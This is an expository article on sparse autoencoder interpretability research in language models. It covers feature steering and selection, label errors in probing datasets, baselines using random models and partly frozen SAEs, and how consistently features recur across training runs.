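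For each concept, AxBench steered with the feature that best predicted the concept's presence in a text. Arad and colleagues (2025) later objected that SAEs steer well if researchers instead select features by their effect on the output. If that is right, AxBench underestimated SAE steering because it selected features by what activates them.

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang and colleagues compared each SAE's automated interpretation score with its average steering score on 100 features, using 90 SAEs from three language models. The rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means that the SAE with the better interpretation score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% if the two scores were unrelated. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, with a $\tau$ of 0.54 at an L0 of about 50. It was not statistically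 significant at any of the five higher L0 values, although each of these groups had only 15 SAEs.

To find features that steer well, they then strengthened one feature at a time and measured how much the probabilities of the most likely next tokens changed. Selecting features that caused large changes raised steering scores by an average of 52.52% over the selection method of Arad and colleagues. This compares two ways of choosing features, so it does not show that SAE steering now beats prompting. They also tested several groups of features and kept the best group for each SAE, which would exaggerate the gain if they used the same instructions to choose the group and to score it.

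After this selection, the correlation with interpretability disappeared. The paper takes this as evidence that interpretability is irrelevant for the features that steer best. But according to its outline of the method, the correlation is between interpretation scores and how much selection improved steering, and SAEs that steered badly at first have more room to improve. A correlation near zero would then mean only that SAEs with high interpretation scores improve no more than others do.

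### What triggers a feature and what it does

A language model predicts the next token, so we should expect many features to respond to one thing and promote another. For example, the apostrophe feature that Cunningham and colleagues studied fires on apostrophes and makes "s" more likely, so it would be a poor choice for making the model write more apostrophes.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, examine a feature's encoder and decoder directions separately, using the weights alone and no input text. They compare the encoder direction with each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token when it enters the model. A close match suggests that the token activates the feature. They compare the decoder direction with the vectors that the model uses to score possible next tokens, which shows what the feature promotes directly. They count a feature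 as semantic if its top tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and a few tokens dominate the list.

In Llama-3.1-8B, many features in the early layers were semantic on the input side, but almost none were after the first third of the model. On the output side, the share of semantic features rose from near zero to over 50% in the final layer. Early features therefore mostly recognise tokens, and late ones mostly predict them. In the Gemma 2 models, the shares on both sides were high near the beginning and end and lower in between. The two sides probably look alike because Gemma uses the same vectors for reading and predicting tokens.

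The percentages depend on thresholds Liu and Deng chose, but the pattern across layers stayed much the same when they changed them. This pattern suggests that an early Llama feature could pass a labelled test for a word and still have little effect when someone uses it to make the model write that word. A late feature might reliably promote a word but fire in contexts that share no obvious concept.

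A feature can also act without promoting any particular token. Its decoder direction can change which positions the current position attends to, or how strongly later positions attend to the current one. Such a feature may seem meaningless if judged by the tokens it promotes, even though the model depends on it.

To check their output-side measure, Liu and Deng ablated 100 semantic features per layer in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B and measured the change in the score of the token each feature promoted most. They compared this with the change from ablating a non-semantic feature that fired at the same position and contributed a vector of the same length. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, with typical changes of 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the non-semantic feature. The weights therefore predict a real effect on the output. But the test measured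 only the token that the semantic feature promoted most, so the non-semantic features may have had large effects on other tokens.

### How labels and edits can mislead

A probing dataset's labels reflect the tester's concept, which may differ from the model's. A commenter on the DeepMind results imagines an SAE with a feature for "schmarmful intent", which matches the dataset's definition of harmful intent in nearly all cases. A linear probe trained on the labels would predict them better than this feature would. But if the model acts on schmarmful intent, the feature is a better guide to its behaviour. The commenter suggests testing whether features predict what the model does, such as refusing a request, instead of a dataset's labels.

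Labels can also be wrong. In CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that fires on ungrammatical text, with an AUC of 0.76. Many of its apparent mistakes were on sentences wrongly labelled as grammatical. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample. On the disputed sentences, the single feature did better than a probe with 128 features, which did better than logistic regression.

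But this comparison favours weak classifiers, because one that reproduced the original labels perfectly would score zero on the disputed sentences, while random guessing would score 50%. On the whole test set with corrected labels, all three had about the same accuracy. The feature is good evidence that the dataset has errors, but not that SAEs detect grammar better than ordinary probes do.

Ablation has a different weakness, because it removes everything the feature adds. If a feature fires at strength $z$, removing it lowers the activation along any other unit direction $u$ by $z\,(d_i \cdot u)$. At a strength of 50 and a cosine of 0.12, that is 6 units, the same as removing a feature that points exactly along $u$ and fires at 6. A strong feature can affect a behaviour through a small component that has little to do with its name, as "short" did with spelling. Repeating the ablation with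 the suspected component left in place, as Chanin and colleagues did for "short", shows how much of the effect depends on it.

Steering can produce effects that never occur in normal use. Suppose a later neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(d_i \cdot x - 10)$, and $d_i \cdot x$ never exceeds 8 on ordinary text, so the neuron never activates. If a researcher adds the feature at twice its maximum activation of 8, the neuron receives an input of at least 16 wherever the component was not negative, and starts to influence the output. This effect does not show what the feature does on ordinary text. AxBench's fluency rating detects steering that garbles the text, but it can miss a strange effect that leaves the text fluent. An effect is more convincing if it appears at strengths the feature normally reaches.

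Ablation creates unusual states too, since removing "French text" from a French sentence leaves all its other French features active.

### Finding concepts nobody has labelled

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that the negative results all come from tasks in which the concept is known in advance, such as probing, steering and removing knowledge. They argue that SAEs should be more useful when the task is to discover an unknown concept, as in "What makes people click on a headline?"

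In their main example, they train an SAE on embeddings of headlines, pick the features that best predict clicks, and have a language model describe them. One resulting hypothesis was that headlines mentioning surprise or shock get more engagement. Researchers can then label headlines for surprise directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE. A feature that misses a third of surprising headlines would be a poor detector, but it can still suggest a correct hypothesis.

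However, the final check only catches false leads. It cannot reveal a concept that the SAE failed to represent, or one whose feature missed so many cases that it no longer predicted clicks. It can also confirm a hypothesis that is too narrow. If blue pictures get more clicks but the SAE has a feature only for blue squares, blue squares will pass the test. Researchers will not learn that the shape is irrelevant unless they test colour and shape separately.

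SAE features should be compared with baselines when they are used for discovery as well as for probing. They helped Smith and colleagues notice that only their harmless prompts contained questions, a flaw that a probe could have exploited. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written texts, where a feature for punctuation scored an AUC of 0.82 because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. But an ordinary logistic regression would also have revealed this flaw, since it responded most to punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text.

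The headline method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic modelling, counting word sequences or asking a language model for hypotheses, and human raters found them more helpful. This is the best evidence for the discovery argument, although Movva is an author of both the method and the position paper. A linear probe finds one direction for one question, whereas an SAE gives many candidates that a person can examine separately.

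A newer result seems to challenge the pessimism about known concepts as well. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan and colleagues trained classifiers on SAE features to recognise AI-written text. These are the AUC scores on familiar texts and on the hardest of their new test sets for classifiers that used all features:

| Detector | Familiar texts | New texts |
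|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned as a detector | 99.8 | 85.6 |
| SAE features of the original model | 97.1 | 94.2 |
| SAE features of the fine-tuned model | 99.5 | 83.1 |

The SAE classifier generalised much better than the fine-tuned detector when it used the original model's features, but this advantage disappeared when it used the fine-tuned model's features. Fine-tuning therefore probably caused the poor generalisation, and a linear probe on the original model, which the main comparison does not include, might have avoided it just as well. The clearer benefit is that people can inspect the classifier. It still scored 95.3 on the new texts when Dugan and colleagues adapted the SAEs to the original model's activations on the detection data and kept only features with accurate descriptions.

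Marks sees a further use for SAEs that doesn't fit the division between known and unknown concepts. A researcher may know which concept to remove but have no data that isolates it. Suppose every nurse in the training data for a classifier of professions is a woman and every professor is a man. A linear probe trained on these labels could learn either profession or gender. With an SAE, a person can read the feature descriptions and exclude the features about gender. Deleting gendered words also works well in the standard test of this idea, so the test is too easy to show that SAEs are needed. But the probing results don't count against this use, because the baselines that beat SAEs all had labels for the target concept.

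## Random baselines and repeated training

A high score is evidence that a feature reflects learning only if features that reflect no learning usually score lower. Suppose 80% of SAE features from a trained language model score above 0.8 on automated interpretation. If only 10% of features from an untrained model do, a score above 0.8 multiplies the odds that a feature came from the trained model by eight. If 75% do, it multiplies those odds by only about 1.07, so the score is almost no evidence of learning.

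An SAE study involves two trained networks, the language model and the SAE, and researchers can randomise either one. Randomising the language model shows what scores are possible when the model has learned nothing. Randomising part of the SAE shows how much of a score depends on what that part learned.

### SAEs on untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on four altered versions of these models:

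- All weights replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance as each original weight matrix.
- The same replacement, but with the trained token embeddings and output matrix left in place.
- The model as it was before its first training step.
- A control that keeps the trained weights but replaces the embedding of every token with fresh noise, so that the same word looks different each time it occurs.

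The experiment used TopK SAEs with 32 active features and scored 100 randomly chosen features per SAE by fuzzing. On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and the three versions with random weights overlapped. The noise control stayed near chance, which shows that not every description gets a high score.

The overlap was smaller in small models such as Pythia-70M, where features from random weights scored noticeably lower than those from trained weights, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in their one-layer model. Earlier work on chess-playing models also found much more meaningful structure in trained weights than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because many of its concepts are rare words, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork doesn't have to be rare.

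In the untrained version of Pythia-6.9B, one feature fires on "trainers" whether the text is about tennis coaches, medical training equipment or running shoes. An untrained model can support such a feature because the same token always enters it as the same vector. The feature is easy to describe, so it can score well even though it doesn't distinguish between the word's meanings.

Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each feature's activation over different tokens. A feature that fires on a single token has an entropy of zero, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. Features from models with random weights generally had low entropy at every layer, while in the trained models entropy rose with depth. In the random models, higher-entropy features also tended to have worse interpretation scores. The trained model had some features with both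 high entropy and high scores, which the random models did not reproduce.

A little algebra shows why word identity survives random weights. If an activation vector is a sparse sum $x = Dz$, with the concept directions in the columns of $D$ and their strengths in $z$, then a random linear layer $W$ turns it into

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The directions have changed, but the same sparse list $z$ still describes the vector. Random layers may also add sparsity. When Heap and colleagues passed either sparse sums or Gaussian noise through a small random network, the outputs were almost equally easy to encode sparsely. They leave open whether preserving or adding sparsity matters more in transformers.

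An SAE on a random network is arguably doing its job, since the activations do distinguish "trainers" from other words. Heap and colleagues accept this, and they do not claim that SAEs on trained models find nothing more. Their result shows only that a high average score does not establish that an SAE has found learned concepts. The average also failed to reflect reconstruction quality on Pythia-1B, where an SAE with only twice as many features as dimensions and four active features reconstructed much worse than their standard SAE but had similar interpretation scores.

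### Freezing parts of the SAE

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised the SAE, in the same study as their synthetic test. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions, while the encoder trains normally.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random directions, so training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.
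- A soft-frozen decoder can move, but each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.

The SAEs had 73,728 features and read layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. These are the averages over three runs for BatchTopK with 160 active features:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
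| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Results for JumpReLU were similar. The full SAE had an explained variance of 0.85, compared with only 0.58 when the decoder was frozen and 0.60 when the encoder was frozen. On automated interpretation, the soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE scored 0.88 and the full one scored 0.90. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

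Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines match trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on every test. The soft-frozen decoder comes close on reconstruction, interpretation and RAVEL, and the fully frozen decoder comes close on probing. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on one-feature probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. Three runs per version are too few for the remaining comparisons to establish that the versions are equal.

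Baselines sometimes score close to trained SAEs for reasons that have little to do with random features. An edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5 on RAVEL, so the frozen decoder's 0.55 is near the bottom of the useful range. On layer 19, the fully trained SAE scored 0.51 and the baselines scored 0.49 to 0.51. Because the trained SAE barely beat an edit that changes nothing, we cannot tell from this comparison whether training helped.

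Interpretation scores and probing depend only on the SAE's activations, which the encoder determines. An SAE with a frozen decoder still learns when its features should fire, so its 0.69 on probing does not come from random features. The frozen encoder is the better random baseline for both tests, and it did clearly worse, though its 0.64 on probing is still well above the 0.50 that guessing would give. The language model's activations are full of information, and among 73,728 random directions some will happen to track almost any common concept.

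### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

A cosine of 0.8 with the starting point leaves more freedom than it seems to. A decoder direction at this limit has the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $r$ is the random start and $u$ is any direction perpendicular to it. Training chooses $u$. In 2,304 dimensions, a random $r$ is almost perpendicular to any given concept, so $u$ can point almost exactly at the concept. The feature then has a cosine of about 0.6 with it, far more than a typical random direction has.

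Several such features can do better together. The calculation is not in the paper, but suppose $n$ features all tilt towards the same concept, fire equally strongly and have perpendicular random parts. Their sum has a cosine with the concept of

$$\frac{0.6\,n}{\sqrt{0.36\,n^2 + 0.64\,n}}$$

This value is 0.73 for two features, 0.83 for four and 0.92 for ten. An SAE with 160 active features has enough to include some groups of this kind.

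Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen SAE cannot have found the model's concepts, because the chance that a given direction lies within a cosine of 0.8 of any starting direction is below one in $10^{315}$. This is a good argument against near-exact matches, but a feature that has a cosine of 0.6 with a concept's direction has still learned a great deal.

The paper's own tests with stricter limits support the same conclusion. At a limit of 0.95, a feature can reach a cosine of only about 0.31 with a concept, yet explained variance was 0.69, compared with 0.43 when the decoder was fully frozen at the same kind of random start. Letting features tilt this slightly therefore closed about 60% of the gap between the frozen decoder and the fully trained SAE.

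The soft-frozen decoder is better described as a restricted SAE than a random one. It is still a useful check on the metrics, because RAVEL scores did not suffer even though 64% of the squared length of a direction at the limit is random. A good RAVEL score is therefore weak evidence that individual decoder directions match concepts. Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit of 0.8 after noticing that an ordinary JumpReLU SAE reached most of its final explained variance within 5% of training, while most of its decoder directions were still close to their starting points. They suspect that SAEs often improve reconstruction through small adjustments, but do not claim to have confirmed it.

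### Matching features across runs

If an SAE finds concepts that exist in the model, a second SAE trained from different random weights should find many of the same ones. Checking this requires matching features across the two runs, since feature 12 in one need not correspond to feature 12 in the other.

The simplest rule pairs each feature with its nearest neighbour by cosine, but several features can have the same nearest neighbour. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose feature A1 has cosines of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has 0.85 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. B1 is the nearest neighbour of both. The algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because $0.8 + 0.85$ is more than $0.9 + 0.1$.

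In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired features across SAEs twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on Pythia-160M with the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, shared only 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,072 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

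Earlier reports had found less variation between training runs. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) described its runs as robust to the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights, and Leask and colleagues found counterparts for 94% of features in equally wide SAEs. Paulo and Belrose attribute much of the difference to SAE design and size. In their tests, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs at the same sparsity. Wider dictionaries and more active features reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it.

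They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35% of an average SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of recurring in each run, this share would be $0.58^8$, or about 1%. So features must differ greatly in how often they recur, with some appearing in nearly every run and others in almost none.

### Subspaces that recur when features do not

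In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often individual features reappear when training is repeated. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active, changing only the starting weights. A feature's reappearance rate is the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. About 52% of features were stable, with a rate of at least 95%, and about 10% were unstable, with a rate of at most 5%. Training on up to 10 billion tokens lowered the unstable share only to about 8%.

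Unstable features mattered less to the model. Removing random sets of stable features did far more damage to reconstruction and next-word prediction than removing sets of unstable features four times as large. The unstable sets were larger because unstable features fire less often. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. A typical unstable feature fires on words that begin with "Tor", and a typical stable one fires on "so as to" and similar phrases.

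Gerasimov and colleagues propose that many unstable features are different ways of dividing the same region of activation space. One run might learn features along the three axes of a three-dimensional region, while another learns a feature along $(1, 1, 1)/\sqrt{3}$. This feature lies in the same region, but its cosine with each axis is 0.58, so it would not count as a match.

A test of the idea used artificial data in 32 dimensions, built from 80 general directions and 20 directions confined to a plane. SAEs recovered the 80 general directions almost perfectly in every run. The directions from the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25, although the SAEs recovered the plane itself to a considerable extent.

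In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable features also captured unstable features from other runs well. But this shared region is large. By a measure of effective dimension, unstable features occupied 59% to 65% of the space, compared with about 80% for stable ones, and some of this difference would arise because there are fewer unstable features. Knowing that a feature lies within several hundred shared dimensions does not help much with naming it. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence supports one mechanism but does not prove that it produces every unstable feature.

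Recurrence across training runs distinguished a trained model from a random one, which interpretation scores had failed to do. When the training was repeated on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of features that recurred fell sharply across a wide range of cosine thresholds, although features could still have high interpretation scores.

They also used recurrence to build a better dictionary. They pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most reproducible features and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. Explained variance was about the same as for an ordinary SAE, and the interpretation score rose from 0.82 to 0.85. Some features became less reproducible after this training, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction.

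### More data and better matches

The amount of training data affects reproducibility much more than it affects most benchmark scores. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors with an SAE trained on 500 million. In the table of results for Gemma-2-2B, "same partner" means the encoder and decoder pairings agree, and a strict match also requires both cosine similarities to exceed 0.7.

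| Activation vectors | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, strict match | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

Reconstruction was already close to the 500-million reference at 25 million, and one-feature probing changed little. Interpretation scores did not rise consistently with more data. A researcher who stopped training when these scores levelled off could therefore get a dictionary in which most features would change with further training.

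The study leaves some doubt about what caused the improvement. Ghosh and colleagues say they kept the number of training steps fixed and used each selected vector only once. Both cannot be true if the batch size was constant, so the smaller runs may have had less training as well as less data.

The SAEs may also have shared their starting weights. Two of the three example pairs in the paper, including feature 2782, have the same number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started independently. Features could then match the same partner because their weights still partly resemble the shared starting weights, even after they have come to represent different things. The two versions of feature 2782 have an average cosine similarity below 0.2, and one fires on the word "average" while the other fires on mathematical formatting.

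### What a failure to recur means

A feature that appears in only one run can still describe something real. In one of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases had an interpretation score of 0.87, but its alignment with its assigned partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. If a model represents far more rare concepts than an SAE has room for, each run may store a different subset of them. The other run may also have split the concept or combined it with another, so that no single direction matches the feature.

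Features that appear in one training run but not another are evidence against treating any single dictionary as the definitive list of the model's features. A feature's absence from one dictionary is also only weak evidence that the model lacks it, since a dictionary from another run might contain it.

A feature that recurs across training runs can still be wrong, because if the loss favours a wrong feature, every run can learn it. SAEs with an L1 penalty were the most reproducible in both seed studies, but Karvonen and colleagues found that they had the worst absorption. A "starts with S" feature that skips "short" could therefore appear in every run. Runs trained on the same text also reproduce any quirks of that text.

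### Choosing a comparison for a claim

The right comparison removes the thing that the claim gives credit to and keeps everything else:

| Claim | Comparison | Result that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The language model's layers learned the concept | The same SAE on a copy with random layers and trained embeddings | No feature of the copy detects the concept as well, even when the usual words are missing |
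| SAE training found when the concept occurs | A frozen encoder, with the same search for the best feature | The trained feature detects the concept better on new text |
| Training found decoder directions that are useful for editing | A fully frozen decoder | Edits work better than with the frozen decoder and clearly better than a trivial edit |
| The feature does not depend on the starting weights | Several runs on the same data with independent starting weights | The feature reappears in most runs |
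| The feature does not depend on the corpus | Runs on different text | The feature reappears and fires on the same concept |

Korznikov and colleagues recommend using the same data and settings for the frozen versions as for the full SAE, and reporting the gap on each metric separately instead of a single pass or fail. Adding the soft-frozen decoder can help check how sensitive a metric is to noise in the directions. Reappearance rates also need a baseline, and the random GPT-2 in Gerasimov and colleagues' study is a good example.

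A few runs are enough to identify features that nearly always recur, but not to show that a feature almost never recurs. If a feature is missing from all of five further runs, its true reappearance rate could be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. After ten runs without the feature, the upper limit is 26%, and after 95 it is about 3%. In Korznikov and colleagues' set-up, each SAE took about 12 hours on one GPU, so training three frozen versions and five repeats would take about four days.
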